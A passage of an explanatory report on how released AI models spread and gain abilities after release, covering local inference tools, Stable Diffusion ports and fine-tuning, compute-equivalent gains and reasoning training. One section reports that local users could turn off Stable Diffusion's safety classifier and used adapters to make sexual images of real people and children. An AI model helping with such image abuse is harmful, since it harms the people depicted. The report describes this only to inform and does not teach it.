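The laptop's disadvantage is much greater when it reads a prompt, because a chip can process many prompt tokens each time it fetches a weight, which makes arithmetic the bottleneck. LLaMA 7B needs about 1.3 × 10^14 operations to read a 10,000-token prompt. At peak speed, that takes 19 seconds on the M2 and less than half a second on the A100. This affects coding agents most, since they read long files and logs before writing a few lines.

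### Why mixture-of-experts models suit home machines

A computer running a dense model has to read all the model's weights for each token, but with a mixture-of-experts model it can read just a small share of them. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, a mixture-of-experts model, has about 21 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token. Mistral's Devstral Small 2, a dense model, has 24 billion and uses them all. At 4.5 bits per weight, gpt-oss-20b needs 12 GB of memory and Devstral needs 13.5 GB. An M2 laptop would read only 2 GB per token for gpt-oss-20b, which allows up to 49 tokens per second, compared with up to 7 for Devstral.

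The effect is larger for models that no gaming card can hold. The gpt-oss-120b model has about 117 billion parameters and uses 5.1 billion per token. At 4.5 bits per parameter, its weights would take 66 GB, which fits in a desktop computer with 96 GB of ordinary memory. A memory bandwidth of 90 GB per second would limit it to 31 tokens per second, while a dense model of the same size could not reach 1.5. Ordinary memory is cheap but slow, which suits mixture-of-experts models because they read only a small share of their weights for each token. Users often keep the parts used for every token on the graphics card and leave the experts in main memory.

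Kimi K3 is too large even for this approach. Generating each token at 4 bits requires reading about 52 GB, so the same desktop would produce fewer than 2 tokens per second even if it had enough memory.

Even for a small model, some tasks need more memory than the file size suggests. *In harmony with gpt-oss* (Mavrin, 2026) points out that OpenAI gives 16 GB as the requirement for gpt-oss-20b, but that coding tasks need room for at least 128,000 tokens. The cache for that many tokens pushes the total above 16 GB.

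### Attention kernels, paged memory and speculative decoding

llama.cpp made models run on more kinds of hardware. Researchers elsewhere were making inference faster on hardware that already ran them, and three of their techniques are now common.

FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues introduced in 2022, is a faster kernel for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the earlier ones. A standard kernel writes the full table of comparison scores to the chip's main memory and reads it back. The table has one entry for every pair of tokens, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the table's size. FlashAttention works through the table in small tiles that fit in the chip's fast internal memory and keeps running totals, so it never stores the whole table. Its output is mathematically the same as the standard kernel's.

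vLLM is a program for serving many users at once. Earlier servers reserved one unbroken stretch of memory for each user's KV cache, long enough for the longest possible reply. Woosuk Kwon and colleagues, who presented vLLM in 2023, measured that only 20 to 38 percent of this memory held useful data in the systems they examined. vLLM divides the cache into small blocks and assigns them as the text grows, much as an operating system assigns pages of memory to programs. A server can then fit more conversations into the same chip. Each time it reads the weights, it can produce one token for every conversation, so the cost per token falls. Someone using a model alone at home gains little from this.

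Speculative decoding uses a small model to speed up a large one. The small model guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all the guesses in a single pass. Checking five tokens takes little longer than generating one, because the chip reads the weights only once. If the large model accepts each guess with probability a, and the small model makes k guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

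(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a)

With an acceptance rate of 80 percent and four guesses, this comes to 3.4 tokens. The actual speed-up is smaller because the small model also takes time. It is smaller still for a mixture-of-experts model, since different tokens may use different experts and the chip then has to read more weights.

Yaniv Leviathan and colleagues at Google, who published the method in 2022, designed the acceptance rule so that the output follows the large model's probabilities exactly. The program accepts a token if the large model's probability for it, p, is at least the small model's, q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p ÷ q. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model gave a higher probability than the small model did.

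| Technique | Reported gain | Baseline | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory mapping | Loads 100 times faster in half the memory | llama.cpp's earlier loader | None |
| FlashAttention | Trains GPT-2 up to 3 times faster, or 1.7 times | Hugging Face's code, or Nvidia's Megatron-LM | Same apart from tiny rounding differences |
| vLLM's paged memory | Serves 2 to 4 times as many requests at the same delay | FasterTransformer and Orca, two earlier servers | Same apart from tiny rounding differences |
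| Speculative decoding | Generates text 2 to 3 times faster | Google's standard code for the same model, T5-XXL | Same probabilities, though a given random draw may differ |
| 4-bit weights | Cuts the file to less than a third | 16-bit weights | Changes, usually slightly |

Multiplying these figures together would greatly exaggerate the total gain. The FlashAttention result comes from training, vLLM's from a busy server, and speculative decoding's from generating text on specialized Google chips. The size of each gain also depends heavily on the baseline, as the two FlashAttention figures show. A speed-up over slow research code may be of little use to a company that already runs well-tuned software.

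### The project since 2023

llama.cpp collected 19,000 stars, the bookmarks that users of the code-sharing site GitHub give to projects, in its first month. Its contributors included a programmer known only as Slaren, who Tunney wrote had come from 4chan and who added the first working memory mapping. The current README of *llama.cpp* lists formats from 1.5 to 8 bits and support for chips from Apple, Intel, AMD, Nvidia, Qualcomm, Huawei and several other makers.

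In February 2026 Gerganov's company, ggml.ai, joined Hugging Face, which runs the main website for sharing open-weight models. The two teams planned to make new models work in llama.cpp with a single click and the software easier for casual users to install. In September Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Nvidia's chief executive promised that developers would not need Nvidia chips to use the platform (Huang, 2026, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*). The US Justice Department has asked whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). As of 4 December, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal*).

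The sale would give Nvidia ownership of software that let LLaMA run without Nvidia hardware. But llama.cpp has a permissive open-source licence, so anyone could continue development from an existing copy.

By 2026, running a model locally was easy, but getting good work out of it as a coding agent was harder. In a March comment that Willison (2026) reproduced, Gerganov attributed the difficulty mostly to the harness (the program that connects a model to tools such as a command line) and the templates that format the conversation. Different groups build each part of the chain between the user's request and the result, and Gerganov thought that what users saw was very probably "still broken in some subtle way".

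*Does Pi Outperform Codex CLI for Local Models* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 kept saving its work in the wrong folder when it ran in a harness called Pi, which does not tell the model which folder it is in. Other models inferred the folder from context, but Qwen 3.6 seems to have learned a strong tendency to use the temporary folder.

Mavrin's experiments suggest how much such mismatches can lower a model's score. OpenAI reported that gpt-oss-120b solved 62.4 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, but the model scored only 26 percent on the public leaderboard, which uses a generic harness. In the leaderboard's logs, Mavrin found 860 calls to a file-editing tool that OpenAI had evidently used in training but the generic harness did not offer. Mavrin then built a harness with the expected tools and message format for the smaller gpt-oss-20b,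 which scored 60.4 percent, nearly matching the 60.7 percent OpenAI had published.

The model had already reached this level in OpenAI's own tests, and better software let outsiders reproduce it. Such a jump can be mistaken for a large gain in ability after release. Tests for dangerous capabilities can miss more than half of what a model can do if the harness is poorly matched to it.

Local agents are also improving. In June 2026, Gerganov called Qwen3.6-27B "a very capable local model for coding tasks" in another comment that Willison (2026) reproduced. He reported using it almost daily for six weeks, on an M2 Ultra or an RTX 5090, for small, routine tasks with a stripped-down version of Pi as the harness.

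### More users and more attempts

Two weeks after Meta's announcement, the hardware requirement for LLaMA 7B had fallen from a graphics card with about 22 GB of memory to a laptop with about 4.5 GB free. Quantization and the port both contributed. Willison's laptop had 64 GB, enough for the 16-bit model, so the port mattered most there. A laptop with 8 GB needed both the port and the quantized model.

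The model's peak capability did not rise, since a researcher with a data-centre chip could already get answers at least as good from the original weights. The faster kernels and speculative decoding did not raise it either, because they produce equivalent output sooner.

Cheaper inference lets users make more attempts on the same budget. Touvron and colleagues found that LLaMA 7B solved 10.5 percent of a set of programming problems with one try each, and 36.5 percent with 100 tries each, where one correct try was enough. If speculative decoding makes generation 2.5 times faster, a user can generate 250 tries instead of 100 in the same rented chip time. The extra tries help only if the user can reliably recognize a correct answer.

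If Meta had assumed, when deciding whether to release LLaMA, that only people with expensive Nvidia cards could run it, llama.cpp would have made that assumption false within two weeks, and Meta would have underestimated the number of potential users. A careful test of what the original model could do would have stayed valid, at least until someone trained the weights further.

A drop this sudden is less likely for a new model. Gerganov started with a 16-bit model and research code that nobody had adapted to laptops. Now llama.cpp already exists, and some developers publish 4-bit weights themselves. Developers estimating who can run a model should therefore start from the compressed version on ordinary hardware.

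## Stable Diffusion: what users did with a published image model

Volunteers optimized the image generator Stable Diffusion in a similar way six months before llama.cpp appeared. They cut its memory use within weeks and had it running on laptops and phones within months. Users and researchers also trained it to draw things it could not draw at release, whereas a port like llama.cpp cannot add new abilities to a language model. Some people used these additions to make sexual images of real people. The model's training compute was far below the legal thresholds for the most powerful models.

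### How the model makes an image

A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture is left. Early versions worked on every pixel, which was slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) reported in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* that one of the best took five days on an A100 chip to make 50,000 images, or nearly nine seconds each. They also noted that most of the bits in a digital image record details people cannot see, so they first trained a separate network, the autoencoder, to compress a picture into a small grid of numbers and turn the grid back into a picture. Diffusion takes place on this grid, called the latent representation. In Stable Diffusion, a 512 × 512 picture with three color values per pixel (786,432 numbers) becomes a 64 × 64 × 4 grid (16,384 numbers), which is 48 times smaller.

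During training, a program adds random noise to the grid of a real picture. The main network, called the U-Net, sees the noisy grid and the picture's caption and learns to predict the noise:

loss = average of (noise added − noise predicted)²

To make a new picture, the software takes four steps:

1. A text encoder turns the user's prompt into lists of numbers.
2. The program fills a grid with random noise.
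3. The U-Net predicts the noise in the grid, and the program removes part of it. This step repeats many times.
4. The autoencoder turns the finished grid into a picture.

The third step has to repeat because many different pictures could lie behind the same heavy noise, and the network's best single guess is a blurry average of them. Each small step narrows the possibilities. The network also makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt and one without, and the program exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely:

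noise estimate = prediction without prompt + s × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt)

The *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, from CompVis, the university research group behind the model, includes example code that sets the guidance scale s to 7.5. CompVis tested the model with 50 steps, or 100 passes through the U-Net at two per step. Each pass takes about 0.7 trillion operations, so one picture needs roughly as much arithmetic as LLaMA 7B uses for 5,000 tokens. Halving the number of steps nearly halves the time needed to make a picture.

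The model's weights take up little memory. Its roughly 1.07 billion parameters fill 4.3 GB at 32 bits each, or 2.1 GB at 16. Attention needs much more memory on large pictures, because the U-Net compares every position in the grid with every other. A grid of 64 by 64 has 4,096 positions, so one comparison table has 16.8 million entries. Each of the largest layers computes eight such tables for each of the two predictions, which together take up about 0.5 GB at 16 bits. Doubling the picture's width and height makes the tables 16 times larger, or about 8.6 GB.

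### From a 10 GB graphics card to a phone

Stability AI, the start-up that supplied the computing power, released the weights to researchers on 10 August 2022. Its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* gave the memory requirement as under 10 GB on a consumer graphics card. The public release followed on 22 August, and *Stable Diffusion Public Release* gave a lower figure of 6.9 GB. Willison (2022), in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, saw a crucial difference from OpenAI's DALL-E in Stability AI's release of the entire model, which anyone with a powerful enough graphics card could run.

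The company expected the memory requirement to fall further. It recommended Nvidia chips but promised versions for AMD chips and Apple laptops. The Decoder's *Open Source DALL-E "Stable Diffusion" is now available via website* had already reported that the model was expected to run in 5.1 GB of memory, and on MacBooks at several minutes per image. By 31 August, without waiting for the official versions, volunteers had published instructions for running the model on the GPU of Apple's M1 chip. A programmer with the username basujindal cut memory use to 2.4 GB by loading only the part of the model in use and computing the attention tables in slices. This slowed image generation but did not noticeably change the images.

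The table lists later results on different machines, so its times show what became possible on each device, not how much any one technique helped.

| Date | Who | Result |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Divam Gupta, an independent developer | DiffusionBee, a Mac app that needs no technical setup |
| November 2022 | Liu Liu, an independent developer | Draw Things, an iPhone app that took about a minute per image and 2 GB of memory |
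| December 2022 | Apple | Official software for running the model on Macs, iPads and iPhones |
| February 2023 | Qualcomm | Under 15 seconds on an Android phone, with 8-bit weights and 20 steps |
| June 2023 | Snap and Northeastern University | Under 2 seconds on an iPhone 14 Pro, with a smaller U-Net and 8 steps |

### From 50 steps to one

Some of the reduction in steps needed no training. Removing noise amounts to following a curved path to the finished picture, and a better numerical method can follow it in fewer, longer steps. Cheng Lu and colleagues at Tsinghua University published such a method, DPM-Solver, in 2022, and about 20 steps became a common setting.

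Going below ten steps usually requires distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher. In October 2023 Simian Luo and colleagues, also at Tsinghua, introduced latent consistency models. The student learns to jump directly from any point on the path to the end, and to give the same answer from neighboring points. The student made usable pictures in two to four steps. It also learned the effect of the double prediction, so each step needed only one pass, and a picture that had taken 100 passes could take four. Training the student took 32 hours of A100 time.

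A month later Stability AI published adversarial diffusion distillation. Its student learns from the teacher and from a second network trained to distinguish the student's pictures from real ones. The second network's feedback keeps one-step pictures from turning blurry. The company used the method on SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion, and reported that the result, SDXL Turbo, made a 512-pixel picture in 0.2 seconds on an A100. Human raters preferred the pictures it made in four steps to those the original SDXL made in 50, though SDXL Turbo's pictures varied slightly less.

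Volunteers did most of the early work to reduce the model's memory use, port it and make it easy to install. The largest reductions in the number of steps needed to generate an image came from Tsinghua and Stability AI, which had research staff and data-centre chips. These reductions mostly cut the computing time for images that a patient user could already make.

### Adding a subject, a style or a control

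DreamBooth teaches a model one particular subject, such as someone's dog. Nataniel Ruiz and colleagues at Google and Boston University published the method three days after Stable Diffusion's public release. It fine-tunes the model to connect three to five photographs of the subject with a rare word, so that a prompt can place "the [rare word] dog" on a beach. Training also includes pictures of ordinary dogs that the model itself generated, because otherwise every dog would start to look like the new one.

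DreamBooth added an ability to Stable Diffusion, which could already draw dogs but not a particular dog. Google had developed the method on Imagen, a model it kept private, but volunteers adapted it to Stable Diffusion within weeks. By October 2022 volunteers had reduced the memory needed for training to about 10 GB, which many gaming cards had. Ruiz and colleagues later reported that training took about five minutes on an A100.

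The result was a full copy of the model for every subject, several gigabytes each. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, made such additions small enough to share easily. Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft had introduced it for language models in 2021. It freezes the original weights and learns a correction for selected layers:

new weights = W + B × A

W is a layer's original table of weights, and B and A are two narrow tables whose product is a correction of the same size as W. If W has 1,280 rows and 1,280 columns, it holds 1.64 million weights. With four columns in B and four rows in A, the correction needs only 10,240 numbers, or 0.6 percent as many. Using narrow tables limits how much the correction can change, but it is often enough to capture a face or an art style.

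In December 2022, Simo Ryu, an independent developer, adapted LoRA to Stable Diffusion, producing adapter files of 1 to 6 MB. Hugging Face soon published training code that ran on a gaming graphics card with 11 GB of memory. Users can combine several adapters or switch between them without changing the base model. Luo and colleagues packaged their method for generating images in fewer steps as an adapter of 67.5 million parameters, which works with many customized versions of Stable Diffusion without retraining each one.

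ControlNet, published by Lvmin Zhang and colleagues at Stanford in February 2023, lets users specify what is hard to describe in words, such as a pose or a floor plan, by supplying a sketch, a stick figure or a depth map that the picture must follow. It freezes the model, copies about half of the U-Net and trains the copy to process the new input. The weights connecting the copy to the original start at zero, so the addition has no effect at first and cannot damage the model early in training.

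Zhang and colleagues compared their method, ControlNet, with a depth-controlled model from Stability AI that had been trained on more than 12 million images using thousands of hours of A100 time. They trained a ControlNet on 200,000 images for five days on one RTX 3090 Ti gaming card. Twelve people then tried to tell the two models' images apart and were right 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. For this one ability, a single gaming card could replace a cluster, provided the expensive base model already existed.

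### How much compute the original took

The model card gives 150,000 hours on A100 chips for version 1. At the chip's peak of 312 trillion operations per second, that would be

150,000 × 3,600 seconds × 3.12 × 10^14 = 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP

If the chips ran at half their peak, as the European Commission assumes in its worked examples, the total falls to 8.4 × 10^22.

This estimate is probably too high. The card also lists about 1.13 million training steps at full resolution, with 2,048 pictures per step, or 2.3 billion pictures in total. Training on each picture takes about 2.1 trillion operations, roughly three times as many as making a prediction. The U-Net's training therefore took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. Encoding the pictures and captions took further compute, but much of the gap between the two estimates must come from chips running well below half their peak speed.

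| Level | From chip-hours (8.4 × 10^22) | From training steps (5 × 10^21) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23, the EU's guide figure for a general-purpose model | 1/1.2 | 1/20 |
| 10^25, the EU's presumption of systemic risk | 1/120 | 1/2,000 |
| 10^26, the revoked US reporting threshold | 1/1,200 | 1/20,000 |

Later changes added little to Stable Diffusion's training compute. Five minutes of DreamBooth training uses about 1/1,800,000 of the original chip-hours, and training the latent consistency student model took 1/4,700. Even if the EU lowered its systemic-risk threshold tenfold to allow for gains made after release, the threshold would still be at least 12 times Stable Diffusion's training compute.

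### Sexual images of real people and of children

The misuses CompVis listed included impersonating people without their consent and making sexual content for viewers who had not agreed to see it. The software came with a safety classifier to block unwanted images, but Stability AI told users they could readily adjust it, and users running the software on their own computers did not have to use it.

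The strongest evidence about later modifications comes from Will Hawkins and colleagues at the Oxford Internet Institute. In 2025 they examined two public model-sharing sites and found almost 35,000 downloadable variants made to depict particular people, from celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Users had built the variants from Stable Diffusion and Flux, a newer open-weight model, and had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Women were the target of 96 percent of the variants, and many descriptions signaled an intent to make intimate images. These findings tie the harm directly to additions made after release, but the counts of files and downloads don't show how many abusive images people made.

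The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images online and works to remove them, tracks AI-generated material. In October 2023 it reported that its analysts had assessed 11,108 AI images from a single dark-web forum and judged 2,978 of them criminal under British law. Its more recent figures are higher:

- It identified 8,029 realistic AI images and videos in 2025, 14 percent more than the year before, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026).
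- The number of AI videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* notes that open-source video models became much more widely available that year.
- Reports containing realistic AI material rose from 193 to 491, as told in The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026).

These totals do not separate Stable Diffusion from other models. They are also weak evidence for the true growth rate because they depend on where analysts look and what the public reports, as the foundation says of the videos.

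A similar caution applies to politicians. For *Targeted and Ignored* (2026), Shultz, Heumann and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes, 46 of them women. Manipulated images of eight members, all women, were online at the time. The names of the other 42 appeared next to advertisements for AI tools, or in search results for content that may already have been removed.

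Part of the problem was present at release. CompVis had warned that the training data, a collection of web pictures called LAION-5B, contained adult material. Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the data for version 2.0 in late 2022, but many users kept using version 1.5. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory found that LAION-5B included links to more than 1,000 verified images of child sexual abuse. He recommended that sites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safety measures. Runway, which had published version 1.5, took down its official copy in August 2024, but other copies stayed online.

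### Creative and scientific uses

The same openness also allowed much harmless work. Before the public release, more than 10,000 testers were making 1.7 million images a day, according to Stability AI. Artists later built the model into drawing programs, where it fills in backgrounds or turns a sketch into a finished picture. Two hobbyists, Seth Forsgren and Hayk Martiros, fine-tuned it on pictures of sound frequencies and converted its output into short pieces of music.

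Medical researchers at Stanford fine-tuned Stable Diffusion to draw chest X-rays from written descriptions. When they added these synthetic X-rays to the real ones used to train a disease-detection program, its performance improved by about 5 percent. At Osaka University, Yu Takagi and Shinji Nishimoto used the unmodified model with scans of brain activity to reconstruct what people had been looking at.

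Bingxin Ke and colleagues at ETH Zurich made the largest change to Stable Diffusion's purpose by training it to estimate how far away each point in a photograph is. They trained the new model, Marigold, using only computer-generated scenes and a few days on one gaming graphics card. It beat specialized systems on several standard tests of real photographs. CompVis had not designed Stable Diffusion for measurement, so a test of its image generation at release would not have revealed this potential.

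### The EU ban on "nudification" apps

"Nudification" apps make fake nude pictures of real people. The EU banned them in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the AI Act that has applied to these systems since 2 December 2026. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported that lawmakers agreed on the ban after outrage over images from Grok. Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company runs on its own servers, so this abuse did not require downloadable weights.

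The AI Act's new ban has no compute threshold. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes its two parts. One covers systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material.

The ban applies to a provider, the company or person that puts a system on the market, in two cases. The first is when the system's purpose is to make such material. The second is when the system lacks adequate safeguards and such output is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that is possible without "significant technical modification". The ban applies to a deployer, someone who uses a system professionally, only if they use it for the purpose of making such material. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes private, non-professional use,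 so criminal law has to deal with individuals who make these images at home.

The ban can therefore apply to a small model and not to a very large one. The regulation explicitly allows providers to develop the underlying ability to generate images. If someone gets around a system's safeguards, the corrections that can reasonably be expected of the provider depend partly on how it released the system, including whether it did so as open source.

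Open weights still complicate the ban. It covers AI systems, and the AI Act treats a model as one component of a system, so the ban may be harder to apply to someone who publishes only weights than to someone who publishes an app. It is also debatable whether loading a ready-made LoRA adapter is a significant technical modification, because it changes the model's weights but may take the user only one click. Shultz and colleagues wanted the ban to cover misuse of open-weight models and the websites that lead people to the apps.

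Enforcement has started with companies that authorities can easily identify. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* reports that Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta have received requests for information. Violations of the ban can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

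### What carries over to language models

LoRA works for both image and language models. Like Stable Diffusion, published language models spread too widely for their developers to recall them, and users run them without the developers' filters. In both cases, volunteers made the first ports and chip companies then produced faster ones.

These savings transfer less well to language models. Most write one token after another, so they have no denoising steps to remove. They also have a different bottleneck. Stable Diffusion does about 400 operations for each byte of U-Net weights it reads at 16 bits, while LLaMA 7B does about one when it writes for a single user. Stable Diffusion therefore gained most from fewer steps and faster arithmetic, while language models on home machines gain more from smaller weights. Fine-tuning also depends on size, because even with LoRA a user has to hold the whole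 base model in memory. Stable Diffusion fits on a gaming card during training, but the largest language models are too big to train at home.

Image and language models also differ in how much ability serious harm requires. An abuser needs only a convincing picture of a particular person, which a model with a billion parameters and a small adapter can produce, while a cyberattack on a well-defended company requires a long chain of correct decisions. Stable Diffusion's history gives no evidence that a few megabytes of added weights could give that skill to a language model that lacked it.

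## Fine-tuning, tools and longer reasoning: changes that raise what a model can do

Language models can also gain abilities after release, much as Stable Diffusion did. Someone can train a model further, connect it to a search engine or a calculator, or have it reason at length before it answers. Researchers compare these gains by estimating how much extra training compute would produce the same improvement.

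### Converting an improvement into training compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, introduced the compute-equivalent gain and set out four steps for calculating it:

1. Measure the score of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the enhancement to a model trained with the same compute and measure the score again.
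3. Estimate C′, the training compute with which a model would reach the higher score without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

compute-equivalent gain = C′ ÷ C

For example, researchers at Meta built Toolformer by fine-tuning GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a translation system and a question-answering system. GPT-J had taken about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, which is C. With its tools, Toolformer scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had no tools and took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so C′ must be larger than that. The gain, C′/C, is therefore more than 20.

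The fine-tuning used about 262 million tokens, or 9.4 × 10^18 FLOP by the six-operations formula. That is less than 0.1% of GPT-J's training compute. The estimate of the gain is rough because GPT-3 and GPT-J differ in design and training data as well as in compute.

### A survey of published results

Davidson and colleagues collected results from other papers rather than running their own experiments. They sorted the enhancements into five kinds: tools, prompting, scaffolding, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for fine-tuning. Scaffolding is the software that organizes a model's work, such as a coding agent's harness. Most of the gains they could estimate were above 5, and some were above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1 percent of the original training compute. The table gives one example of each kind.

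| Enhancement | Kind | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time compute, as a share of training | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Tools | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Chain of thought (asking for step-by-step reasoning) | Prompting | Over 9 on several tests | None | Up to 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that explores many attempts | Scaffolding | Over 10 on programming | None | 80 times |
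| Verification | Choosing among answers | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| InstructGPT | Data | Over 3,900 on following instructions; none on many other tests | 0.3% | Unchanged |

In verification, a model writes 100 solutions to a problem, and a copy of the model fine-tuned to recognize correct solutions rates each one. The highest-rated solution becomes the answer. This method let a version of GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion. The smaller model takes less compute to train, but each of its answers takes about seven times as much compute as one from the larger model (200 × 6 ÷ 175), because writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times as much compute as writing one.

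OpenAI made InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 on examples of people following instructions. It then used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and a program makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores predicted which answers human judges would prefer. Davidson and colleagues estimated that the fine-tuning helped as much as increasing compute more than 30-fold, and the reinforcement learning as much as increasing it more than 130-fold, or 3,900-fold combined. They consider this figure too optimistic because it is based on human preference, which OpenAI had trained the model to satisfy. InstructGPT was far better than GPT-3 at doing what users asked, but scored about the same on many standard language tests.

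### Why the gains cannot be multiplied

Multiplying the gains from Toolformer (20×), verification (26×) and a prompt with several solved examples (26× on one set of language tests) gives a combined gain of about 13,500×. For GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model released in 2021, that would mean matching a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the compute of Llama 3.1-405B. Nobody has come close to that performance with a model of GPT-J's size and age.

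One reason is that many enhancements help only with certain tasks. A calculator improves arithmetic, and a verifier trained on mathematics doesn't improve translation. Enhancements that help with the same task often correct the same mistakes, so the second has fewer left to correct. Davidson and colleagues report that as DeepMind added six techniques one after another to AlphaCode, its programming model, the share of problems solved rose from 6.7 to 12.2 percent, but three of the six slightly lowered it. The combined gain was only about 6.

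Gains also depend on model size. Chain of thought usually helps larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer had difficulty learning to use their tools. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), which studies pre-training, treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function of training compute instead of a fixed number. The effect can be large in pre-training. According to a 2026 review by Epoch AI, the transformer's advantage over an older design grew from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16.

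The choice of baseline can matter even more. The estimate for chain of thought came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful and the enhancement look better. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with a different family of models, the gain fell to between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, a set of algebra problems, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, and the calculation gave a meaningless 0.05, even though chain of thought had helped most on those problems. A very high figure can be just as misleading. For one mathematics test, their formula gave a gain of 1.2 million from fine-tuning and voting among answers, mainly because ordinary training improved the score so slowly.

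Later work has not produced a reliable total for these gains. Eli and Joel, who worked on risk assessment with SaferAI, tried to forecast how the gains grow over time and concluded that they needed new experiments, especially on how enhancements combine. Epoch AI's review says that existing estimates do not fully capture improvements made after pre-training, because companies publish too little about the compute these use. Its best guess is that all software progress together cuts the training compute needed for a given ability tenfold each year, with a likely range of 2 to 50 times. That figure includes better data and designs for newly trained models, so it would be a poor estimate of how much a model that has already been released will improve.

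### Reasoning training and longer inference

Developers train reasoning models to work through problems in steps, and at inference these models generate many more tokens for each question. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, described this training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek started from its pre-trained model V3-Base and used reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of human reasoning, to make a model called R1-Zero. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program gave each answer a reward for a correct result and for the required format, and then compared the answers with one another:

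advantage = (reward − average reward of the 16) ÷ standard deviation of the 16

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and the reward depends only on correctness. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes the tokens in the correct answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all 16 answers are wrong, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that question, so the method works only if the model already succeeds occasionally.

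R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent during training. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised it to 86.7 percent. The model's answers grew steadily longer, although DeepSeek did not tell it to reason at greater length. When the company doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens late in the run, length and accuracy both jumped.

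OpenAI has published less about its reasoning model o1, but outsiders can compare its scores with those of GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored about 48 percent and o1-high, the version that reasons longest, scored about 77 percent. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's models, then finds the amount of compute on the curve that matches o1-high's score. By this measure, the improvement was equivalent to about 9 times as much training compute, although the reasoning training probably added less than 20 percent. Across several tests and models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

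Epoch AI attributes roughly equal shares of the gain to the training and to the longer inference. If the total gain is a factor of 10, each contributes a factor of about 3. This split is based on two versions of Anthropic's Claude and holds only if the newer one is the older one with just reasoning training added. Longer reasoning also made Claude write 10 to 20 times as many tokens, so that part of the gain requires extra compute each time a user asks a question.

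The benefit is broad but uneven. About a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement, including one in which the model guesses where a photograph was taken. Mathematics and programming improved most, probably because a program can check the answers during training. Longer reasoning cannot supply a fact the model never learned. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models and found that longer reasoning was not yet effective for tasks that depend heavily on factual knowledge.

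OpenAI and DeepSeek ran these projects in-house, with their own base models, research staff and large clusters of chips. Training R1-Zero took 10,400 steps of 512 answers each, or more than 5 million answers in total.

### A thousand examples and 26 minutes

Outsiders soon found a way to add reasoning to a published model with much less compute. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on only 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Google's Gemini generated the reasoning, so this was also distillation. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. If the chips ran at half their peak speed, that is about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

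They then controlled how long the model reasoned. Whenever it was about to end its reasoning, their program blocked the end marker and added the word "Wait". The model often went back over its work and found a mistake.

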